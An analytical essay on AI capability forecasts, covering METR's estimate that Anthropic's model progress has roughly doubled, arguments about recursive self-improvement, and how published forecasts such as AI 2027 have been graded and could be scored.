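Even if the defenders are completely right, Son's claim is still unsupported. A single dimension would let us rank AI systems and people, and perhaps measure the distances between them. To say that one is 10,000 times smarter than another, we would also need a zero, and correlated scores don't provide one.

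### What the 10,000 could mean

Son could still attach his number to something measurable, such as the odds of winning a contest. Testers could check this by 2035 if the contests were short. To show with 95% confidence that an AI loses no more than once in 10,000 contests, they would need to see it win about 30,000 in a row. That is practical for online chess or short programming problems, but not for projects that take a human expert two weeks.

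Speed would be even easier to test. An AI 10,000 times faster than a skilled person would finish an eight-hour job in about three seconds. METR finds that models are typically only several times faster than people on the tasks the models complete, far short of 10,000 times. But as with Huang's millionfold figure, an increase in speed wouldn't necessarily make the answers better.

Counting copies fits Son's own forecasts well. In July 2026 he predicted 100 trillion AI agents by 2040 (Moise, 2026, *„Era oamenilor” se apropie de sfârșit*). The world will probably have about 9 billion people by then, so that would be about 11,000 agents per person. Counting copies also resembles his description of ASI as many models working together. Testing this by 2035 would require a rule for what counts as an agent and published figures from AI companies on how many they run. But 10,000 agents may still be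 unable to solve a problem that is too hard for each of them.

Task length would need a different baseline, because its unit is already human working time. If the baseline is Astra's horizon of about 40 hours, 10,000 times as long is 400,000 hours, or 200 years of full-time work. The horizon would reach that length in early 2031 if it doubled every four months, or in late 2033 on METR's long-run trend. Checking a horizon that long would be even less practical than checking the 4,000-hour horizon implied by the "250 times" forecast.

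Of the possible meanings, economic output would matter most to SoftBank, which has put nearly $65 billion into OpenAI. In October 2026 Son repeated his projection that AI and learning machines would account for at least 20% of the world's gross domestic product, or $46 trillion, by 2040, according to The Business Times' *SoftBank’s Masayoshi Son has rare cautionary note on AI safety*. Economists would disagree about which output to credit to AI, but they could estimate it. At 20%, AI would produce a quarter as much as the rest of the economy. To produce 10,000 times as much, it would need a share of 99.99%. So if Son's projection for 2040 is even roughly right, his 10,000 can't refer to output.

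## "Twice the pace": METR's assessment of Anthropic and multiples of speed

In June 2026, Masayoshi Son brought forward his date for superintelligence on the grounds that an OpenAI model was designing its successor. If AI is speeding up AI research, models should be improving faster than before. Researchers can test this even on a scale without a true zero, because rates of improvement can still be compared as ratios. METR published such a test of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, concluding that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

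### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, an effort that Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. The team interviewed about 15 employees. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcount, lines of code, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

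The public can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

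METR could, however, compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

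The difference matters because Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

### From 1.1 times to 3 times

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, gives the recent rate as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

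| Basis of the estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, including new unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, as published earlier with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| AECI, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

The 95% interval covers only the noise in one analysis. The wider range, from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9, shows how much the estimate depends on choices such as which models to include and how to fit the lines.

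METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its own index suggests, which would make 1.9 too high, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low. Outsiders have no good way to choose between them.

The newest models strongly affect the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Trends that rest on a few recent models can change greatly with the choice of starting point. In similar trends that Anthropic fitted when Claude Mythos Preview was new, progress had sped up 1.86 times if the faster period began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6.

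A single large improvement can also look like a faster trend. dprkay suspects that Mythos, a larger type of model than the Opus series, brought a substantial jump, and that progress afterwards was moderately faster. A jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one fits METR's chart quite well. METR argues against a jump alone, but even a partial jump would affect a forecast, because Anthropic would keep the gain without being able to count on another one next year.

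nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still active in November 2026, makes a stronger objection. The best score in the industry began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's own scores showed no such change until late 2025. So each company has sped up once, by about a factor of two, and the industry as a whole is not moving four times as fast as it did at first. On this view, METR may have measured the same gain from training models to reason, which reached Anthropic a year late.

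Published scores fit this account. The best ECI score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, almost the same as Epoch AI's rate for the period since April 2024. METR itself says that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. However, Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before its trend changed. This is a difficulty for nostalgebraist, because the late gain would have to come from doing this kind of training on a much larger scale rather than from starting it.

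### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It is confident that the most obvious alternative explanation, faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, did not cause the acceleration. It also found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace.

If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. Employees told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

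Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. His argument concerns the compute that researchers use for experiments, which is separate from the compute in the final training run. Researchers with better assistants have more ideas to test, so a company gains more from buying them extra computing power. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

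L^0.55 × K^0.45,

where L is research labour, by people or AI, and K is the compute available for experiments. If both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion. If only labour increases, it has to grow about 3.5 times to double the speed of software progress.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made compute more useful, AI is partly responsible for the resulting gains. But forecasters should still separate AI's direct effect from the effect of added compute, because a company can give every researcher a better model overnight but can't expand its computing power that quickly.

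### Why METR discounted reports of a twelvefold gain

Anthropic's employees describe much larger effects on their own work. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as without AI, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two of its reasons: people had answered with little effort, and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

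METR had criticised an Anthropic survey before, in its review of the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). It objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their work.

The best-known example of that research is a 2025 experiment, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Afterwards the programmers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

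That experiment used the models of early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how useful AI is now. In a later study, METR (2026) estimated that some of the same programmers took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the study missed programmers and tasks that AI may help most. The first experiment still shows that people can misjudge even whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down.

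The self-reported productivity gains have also risen much faster than the measured pace. LessWrong user wunan shared, but doubted, a median report of a twofold gain among heavy users at Anthropic in late 2025. The Decoder reported that the median among 130 employees was fourfold by March 2026, though Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower. By October the median was twelvefold. If these figures were comparable, staff would have become six times as productive in under a year.

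Even if the twelvefold figure is accurate, it doesn't contradict METR's estimate. In Greenblatt's formula, 12 times as much labour with unchanged compute makes software progress only 3.9 times as fast. Suppose half of all progress in AI comes from better software and half from growth in training compute. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, overall progress would be about 2.5 times as fast, which is within METR's range.

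Counts of code raise the same problem. Anthropic reported that its developers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In July, before METR had seen Anthropic's internal data, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated what the figure implied for research (Kwa, 2026). He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and found that every standard economic model he tried gave a gain of more than two times per researcher. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. In the simplest such model, output is proportional to the amount of code raised to a power. Eight times the code then doubles output if the power is one third, but raises it by about half if the power is one fifth.

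### Double speed over three years

None of these estimates means that Anthropic's models are twice as capable as they were. A car that goes from 50 to 100 kilometres an hour has not doubled its distance from home. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the speed multiplies the exponent:

N = g^(m × y),

where g is the old yearly factor, m is the rate multiple and y is the number of years.

Time horizons have lately doubled about every four months, which means they grow by a factor of 8 each year. Three years at that pace multiplies them by 8^3, or 512. Three years at twice the pace multiplies them by 8^6, or 262,144. A forecaster who reads "twice as fast" as "twice as capable" would predict 1,024, which is too low by a factor of 256. The table shows how the three-year result changes with the rate multiple and with how long the faster pace lasts before growth returns to a factor of 8 a year.

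| Rate multiple | Lasts one year | Lasts two years | Lasts three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 950 | 1,800 | 3,300 |
| 1.4 | 1,200 | 2,700 | 6,200 |
| 2 | 4,100 | 33,000 | 262,000 |
| 3 | 33,000 | 2.1 million | 134 million |

METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 covers everything in the last column, so an estimate of "about twice as fast" leaves the three-year multiple uncertain by a factor of 40,000. How long the pace lasts matters nearly as much. If it stays doubled for only one of the three years, the three-year multiple is a sixty-fourth of what it would be if it stayed doubled for all three. METR measured the past year and did not publish a forecast for later models.

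The doubled pace may not apply to time horizons. If AECI points convert to horizons as ECI points did, at 5 points to a doubling, 29 points a year would mean nearly six doublings, or one about every two months. The doubling time reported from METR's November update was 3.6 months. Published horizons haven't shown the faster trend so far, but the two figures cover different models and periods, so it could still appear later among Anthropic's unreleased models.

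A forecaster who chooses the wrong baseline can also count part of the acceleration twice. METR compares the past year's pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. A growth rate measured in 2026 therefore already includes some of the speed-up, and doubling it because of METR's finding would count that part again.

### The feedback argument

Many people expect the pace to keep rising because better AI can do more of the research that produces better AI. Anthropic calls the end point recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without human help. The company says this hasn't happened and isn't inevitable. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

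Whether the process speeds up or slows down depends on how much faster each generation of AI makes research and how much more research each further improvement takes. Suppose each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast as the generation before it, while each further improvement of the same size takes 1.2 times as much research. Every generation then arrives in 1.2/1.5, or 80%, of the time the last one took. If the first takes six months, ten generations take about 27 months, and the total never reaches 30 months, however many generations follow.

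If we swap the two numbers, each generation takes 25% longer than the last, and the tenth takes almost four years. AI still helps with the research here, but its ability to find improvements grows more slowly than the difficulty of finding them. The doubling in METR's assessment doesn't show which case is closer to reality, because a company can speed up once and then continue at a steady pace.

The shape of the trend could eventually show whether feedback is strong, because strong feedback should keep bending the AECI line upwards. METR fitted a straight line to the scores since October 2025, and nostalgebraist sees roughly straight lines after each company's change of pace. METR did find evidence that some growth rates had risen further recently, and gives this as one reason its estimate might be too low. A year of data from one company is too little to distinguish a gentle curve from a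 straight line.

Several things could limit the feedback. METR's team initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of the opening of METR's report, explains that research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so other inputs would have to increase remarkably. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

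Experiments are probably the tightest limit, because even a much faster researcher has to wait for the computers to finish. AI can help by choosing better experiments or making them run more efficiently, but more ideas won't make the world's supply of computing power grow faster.

Training runs also take time, and GPT-6 Astra's lasted three to four months. A company can train several models at once, as Anthropic evidently does, but a model can't help design its successor until it is at least partly trained. With runs of that length, only three or four generations can build on each other in a year. Developers could shorten the runs or improve an existing model with further training, so training time slows the feedback but doesn't stop it.

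METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis, which is unfortunate because anyone extending the trend needs it more than the headline number.

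### From a research speed-up to a date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has the best-known method for extending the trend. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, measures the speed-up with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The group estimates how long people would need to get from one stage of AI to the next without AI's help, then divides that time by the multiplier. With a multiplier of 20, research that would take people ten years would take six months. The multiplier rises at each stage, so later stages can follow each other very quickly even if they would take people much longer.

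METR's figure has to be converted before it can be used in this calculation. The multiplier covers only algorithmic progress, which *AI 2027* takes to be about half of all progress, and it compares a company's pace with what it would be without AI. METR's figure covers all progress and compares a company's pace with its own past pace. If training compute contributes the other half and hasn't sped up, algorithmic progress must be three times as fast as before for the total to double. The multiplier is then 3 if AI caused the whole increase. If AI caused only 80% of it, algorithmic progress would have been 1.4 times as fast as before without AI, and the multiplier is 3 divided by 1.4, or about 2.1. The difference matters for claims such as Zvi's that the result puts the world several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

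The weakest part of the method is the estimate of how long people would take without AI. Nobody has seen people build an AI that surpasses all human researchers, so the ten years in the example would be a guess. Any error in it would make the forecast time until that date wrong by the same proportion. The future multipliers are also guesses.

Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's own data on the share of its research that Claude leads. In the passage Zvi quotes, he projects that Claude will lead the company's research by the middle of 2027, and that the research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. A share like this can rise quickly while AI takes over the work that is easiest to hand over, then more slowly once only the hardest work is left. METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions alone suggests that much of the hardest work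 remains.

The AECI, like METR's time horizons, favours tasks whose results are easy to check. Ramez Naam's comparison found that models at OpenAI and Google reliably complete much shorter tasks in real research and engineering than benchmarks predict. His argument doesn't depend on METR's data from Anthropic, so the assessment doesn't refute it. METR says the focus on checkable tasks may have led it to overestimate the acceleration, but it also found that the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

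## How these forecasts have fared and how to score one

Of the best-known forecasts that AI will become many times more capable, only Suleyman's from 2023 has reached its deadline, and it almost certainly failed. The others are due in one to nine years, but we can already compare growth so far with the yearly growth factors that most of them imply.

| Forecast | Multiple | Quantity | Yearly factor needed | Yearly factor measured | Status in late 2026 |
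|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, February 2023 | 1,000,000 in ten years | Speed of AI processing | 4 | 2.5 to 3 | Behind |
| Suleyman, September 2023 | 1,000 in three years | Training compute | 10 | 3.9 | Almost certainly failed |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | 100,000 from GPT-4 to the end of 2027 | Effective compute | 11 | 12 to 15 | On course |
| Son, June 2024 | 10,000 times smarter than humans by 2035 | None stated | None | None | Impossible to score |
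| Altman, February 2025 | 10 times cheaper each year | Price of a fixed capability | 10 | 1.7 to 13 | About right for customers who switch models |
| Sacks, May 2025 | 1,000,000 in four years | Computing capacity times algorithms | 32 | 10 | Far behind |
| Suleyman, April 2026 | 1,000 by the end of 2028 | Effective compute | 13 | 12 to 15 | About even |
| Article quoted by Guhlin, June 2026 | 250 by November 2028 | Probably task length | 10 | 10 | On course |
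| Wood, November 2026 | About 4,000 in three years | None stated | 16 | None | Impossible to score |

The figures for effective compute assume that algorithms become 3 times more efficient a year, which is uncertain.

Son's forecast has no yearly factor because he compares future AI with people, not with today's AI. If AI was as smart as a person in June 2024, it has to become about 2.3 times smarter each year to reach his number in 2035. If it was a hundredth as smart as a person, the factor is 3.5. We can't tell which factor applies unless Son places current models on his scale.

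For the other forecasts, we can work out how much of the forecast pace the world has kept up:

pace = ln(measured factor) / ln(forecast factor).

This is the number of doublings that happened divided by the number the forecast needed. It comes to 66% to 79% for Huang, 66% for Sacks and 59% for Suleyman's first forecast. Because growth compounds, a forecast can be fairly close on when AI will reach a given level and still be far off on the level it reaches by a given date. At 59% of the forecast pace, a predicted thousandfold gain in three years would be only about 60-fold, though the full thousandfold would arrive after about five years.

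Many of these forecasts have the same faults. Huang, Sacks and Suleyman gave numbers for hardware and training, which are inputs, and Huang later presented his number as an advance in AI itself. The article Guhlin quoted used "today" as its baseline. The best model's time horizon was at least 16 hours that spring and about 40 by September, so a few months' difference in what "today" means could shift the baseline by as much as 1.3 doublings. Most of the forecasters also assume that growth will continue at a steady rate, which it rarely does.

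Most of these forecasters also have a financial stake in AI's progress. Huang sells chips, Altman and Suleyman run companies that sell AI, and Son's SoftBank has invested heavily in OpenAI. That is a good reason to check what quantity each number refers to, but it doesn't show that the number is wrong. Altman had as much to gain as anyone, and his price rule has been reasonably accurate.

### Testing extrapolation

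Comparing a forecast with a measured trend is useful only if trends tend to continue. METR's time horizons can be used to test whether they do, because METR published a trend in March 2025 and has measured newer models since.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. METR's doubling time was then about seven months, so a model released nine months later should have had a horizon of

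60 × 2^(9/7) ≈ 146 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out that November, and METR measured its horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Both measurements date from January 2026, before METR's statistical correction that March. The extrapolation was too low by a factor of 2.2, or 1.1 doublings.

Sampling error probably doesn't explain most of the miss. The interval for Opus 4.5 extends 0.9 doublings below its central estimate, and the interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet extends 0.8 doublings above its own. If the two errors were independent, they would combine to √(0.9² + 0.8²), or about 1.2 doublings, which could just about explain the miss. But both models attempted the same tasks. If those tasks happened to be unusually easy for AI, both estimates would be too high, and the ratio between them would change much less.

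A shorter, noisier window of data available at the time gave a better forecast than the long one. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's original report had noted that horizons might have doubled every three to five months since 2024, but only six data points supported this. From the same starting point, those rates give 210 to 480 minutes, a range that includes the result.

The shortest window isn't always the best choice. METR's later fit to models since 2024 gives a doubling time of 89 days, which would have predicted about 510 minutes for Opus 4.5. That is 0.7 doublings too high, even though the fit includes Opus 4.5. A single model can lie well above or below the trend line, and an extrapolation that starts from that model carries the difference forward.

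Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made a more careful extrapolation in January 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she explains that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. She then guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

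If no model does much better than GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours before the end of December, Cotra's first forecast will have been 0.7 doublings too low and her revised one at least 1.3 too high. METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a forecaster who has just been too cautious can easily overcorrect. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi worried about the same thing after METR's report on Anthropic, when many people moved their predicted dates earlier. He thought most of them were moving in the right direction, but that some were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a possibility.

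Extrapolation did much worse for tasks that models have to do without writing out their reasoning. Researchers used data from 2019 to April 2026 to predict that the horizon for such tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is imprecise because Astra solves nearly all of the test tasks, but even 15 minutes is more than twice the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

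The date in an earlier forecast by Cotra was off by even more. In 2020 she estimated how much computation human-level AI would need and how fast companies were gaining access to it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that her premises held up remarkably well, but that her central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. Forecasts of this kind divide the increase in computation still needed by its yearly growth rate. An increase of 12 orders of magnitude takes 30 years at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year and 15 years at 0.8, so a forecaster can use the right method and still be off by 15 years.

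All of these first attempts were too cautious, but they mostly concern tasks that a computer can score. On real research tasks, Naam finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of task AI can complete by a factor of more than 100, or 6.6 doublings. The slower pace of METR's contractors, who don't know the projects, could account for about half of those doublings, but the rest would still be a bigger error than any miss on METR's own tasks.

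### AI 2027 graded by its own authors

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it includes many numbers with dates. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable quantities progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Todd cites a later estimate by the group of 70% to 90%.

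The 65% is an average of very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. But the authors expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, and it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The average also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 were about compute, and counting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred to average by category, which gives the lower figure of 65%.

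For task length, the grade depends on which version of the forecast one uses. As of early 2026, the 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecast's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error. By Naam's later comparison with real work, the same scenario was wrong by a factor of 100.

The lowest grade was for how much AI speeds up research. In a reply on Second Thoughts, the authors explained that this grade was low mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting point, not because growth since then had been so slow. Their original estimate was too high, and that error carried through to every later value in the scenario.

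Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace doesn't by itself discredit the forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to the lead author's median when they began writing, and a median leaves a 50% chance that events will move more slowly. At 65% of the pace, the rapid advance that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. The authors also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

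### Panels, surveys and Todd's audit

Groups of forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked 421 people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was almost exactly right on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% actual), too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 80.9% actual), and too low on Cybench, a set of hacking problems (62% forecast, 82% actual).

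The same people underestimated revenue by nearly half. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year, but the total was $30.4 billion. This was partly because the survey used an outdated baseline. It listed current revenue as $4.7 billion, based on a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Applying the growth they expected to the correct baseline gives about $22 billion, so the outdated baseline explains roughly half of the error, measured in doublings.

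These were mostly people who follow AI closely, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a broader panel called LEAP, which includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company heads' claims that superintelligence is imminent. The experts also disagree a great deal. About half of the variation in their forecasts comes from differences between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

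Even a careful panel's forecasts are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported a 23% probability of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, but it had asked experts what share of the panel would say that the world matched that scenario. If every expert were certain that the share would be 23%, the answer would be 23%, but the chance of a majority choosing that scenario would be zero. The institute corrected its wording after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

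Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panelist who founded 80,000 Hours, checked 18 months of forecasts that October in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts less. Most panelists expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by year-end, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

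Company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Progress therefore ran at 33% to 100% of the forecast pace, a range that includes Huang, Sacks and Suleyman's first forecast.

Todd also scored his own forecasts. He had expected 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most panelists expected, but models reached 40% a year early and 94% by September. He blames two mistakes. He had often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster one continued. He had also treated a rise from 10% to 12% as similar to a rise from 2% to 4%. A rise from 10% to 20% is a better match, because it multiplies the odds of success by 2.25, while a rise from 2% to 4% multiplies them by 2.04.

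Todd's audit is good evidence that forecasters underestimated benchmarks and revenue. It is weaker evidence that they will do so again, because the errors aren't independent. Progress sped up in 2024, so anyone who relied on the older trend predicted too little progress on many questions at once. Todd also found that forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far. Similarly, Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful at the rate sceptics predict. Revenue is an obvious exception, since it grew faster than forecasters expected.

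Experts haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress, either. In 2016, a group of 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the results six years later and concluded that, at the broadest level, the researchers had got the pace about right.

### Who chooses the forecasts and who grades them

A collection of forecasts can have almost any success rate, depending on who selects them. In *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger tracks the 12 public predictions it considers the loudest. By August 2026 it had settled five of them, and only the prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

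This tally differs from Todd's result partly because bold claims attract attention, so a list of prominent predictions contains many that go too far. An early tally also contains too many of the most aggressive forecasts, because a prediction for 2025 is graded before a prediction of the same event for 2035. Five results are also a very small sample.

The rest comes from grading forecasts as true or false. If a company leader predicts something for June and it happens in December, it's a miss in the ledger but a small error by Todd's measure. In a more extreme example from *2025 in AI predictions*, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, in 2025. None did, so the grade was "false". According to Todd, over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date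 of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of that kind. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that a newer model had solved one. If the proof holds up, McLau was wrong by about nine months and the researchers' median by about 28 years.

The graders also have a stake in the results. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and helped write the analysis of the 421 forecasters. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so a finding that everyone underestimated the pace of progress supports his case. Both published enough numbers for others to check their conclusions. The ledger is anonymous but links to its evidence.

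### A scoring procedure

Someone who wants to score a capability multiple fairly can work through six steps, the first three of them before the result is known.

1. Fix the quantity, the baseline, the deadline and the source that will settle the result.
2. Convert the multiple N into doublings, log2(N), and work out the doubling time the forecast needs.
3. Extend several trends, fitted to different periods, to the deadline. If they disagree widely, no single one of them should serve as "the trend".
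4. At the deadline, calculate the error as log2(actual/forecast). Half the forecast value then gives −1 and twice the value gives +1. Percentage errors would be −50% and +100%, which makes the cautious forecaster's mistake look twice as bad.
5. Compare this error with the measurement error in both the baseline and the result. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, so an error of one doubling at that level doesn't show that anyone was wrong.
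6. Check whether the result required progress to speed up or only to continue. Someone who extended the latest trend and was right deserves less credit than someone who predicted a change in it.

### "Thousands of times more capable by the end of 2029"

If this claim refers to METR's 50% time horizon, the baseline is GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours, and "thousands" means at least 2,000, the horizon would have to double 11 times. Astra's release is 40 months before the end of 2029, so each doubling would have to take 3.6 months. Patrick Wood's doubling time of 3.0 months therefore implies roughly this claim. The table gives the result for several trends.

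| Doubling time | Doublings by the end of 2029 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (models since 2019) | 6.2 | 73 |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 9.3 | 620 |
| 4 months | 10.0 | 1,000 |
| 3.6 months (reported in November 2026) | 11.1 | 2,200 |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 13.7 | 13,000 |

So for "thousands" to be right, the latest reported rate must last for more than three years, but progress doesn't have to speed up. On METR's long-run trend, the claim would be too high by almost five doublings.

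But nobody could measure a horizon 2,000 times Astra's, which would be 80,000 hours, or 40 years of full-time work. Kinniment and colleagues already warn in the title of METR's November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A question that someone can settle needs a different measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index is probably the best available, because Epoch AI can keep adding harder benchmarks to it.

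The earlier conversion of 5 points to one doubling of the time horizon still seems about right: between GPT-5 and Astra, the index rose 17 points and the horizon grew from 3 hours to about 40, which is 4.5 points per doubling. At 5 points each, 11 doublings are 55 points. The question could then be:

*By 31 December 2029, will Epoch AI have published a score for a publicly available model that is at least 55 points above GPT-6 Astra's score in the same edition of the index?*

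Epoch AI might change the size of a point, so the question can define 55 points as 2.75 times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which is 20 points on the current scale. If Epoch AI stops publishing the index, the question lapses. A "yes" would show that benchmark scores had risen as far as the claim implies, but not that a model could do 40 years of work.

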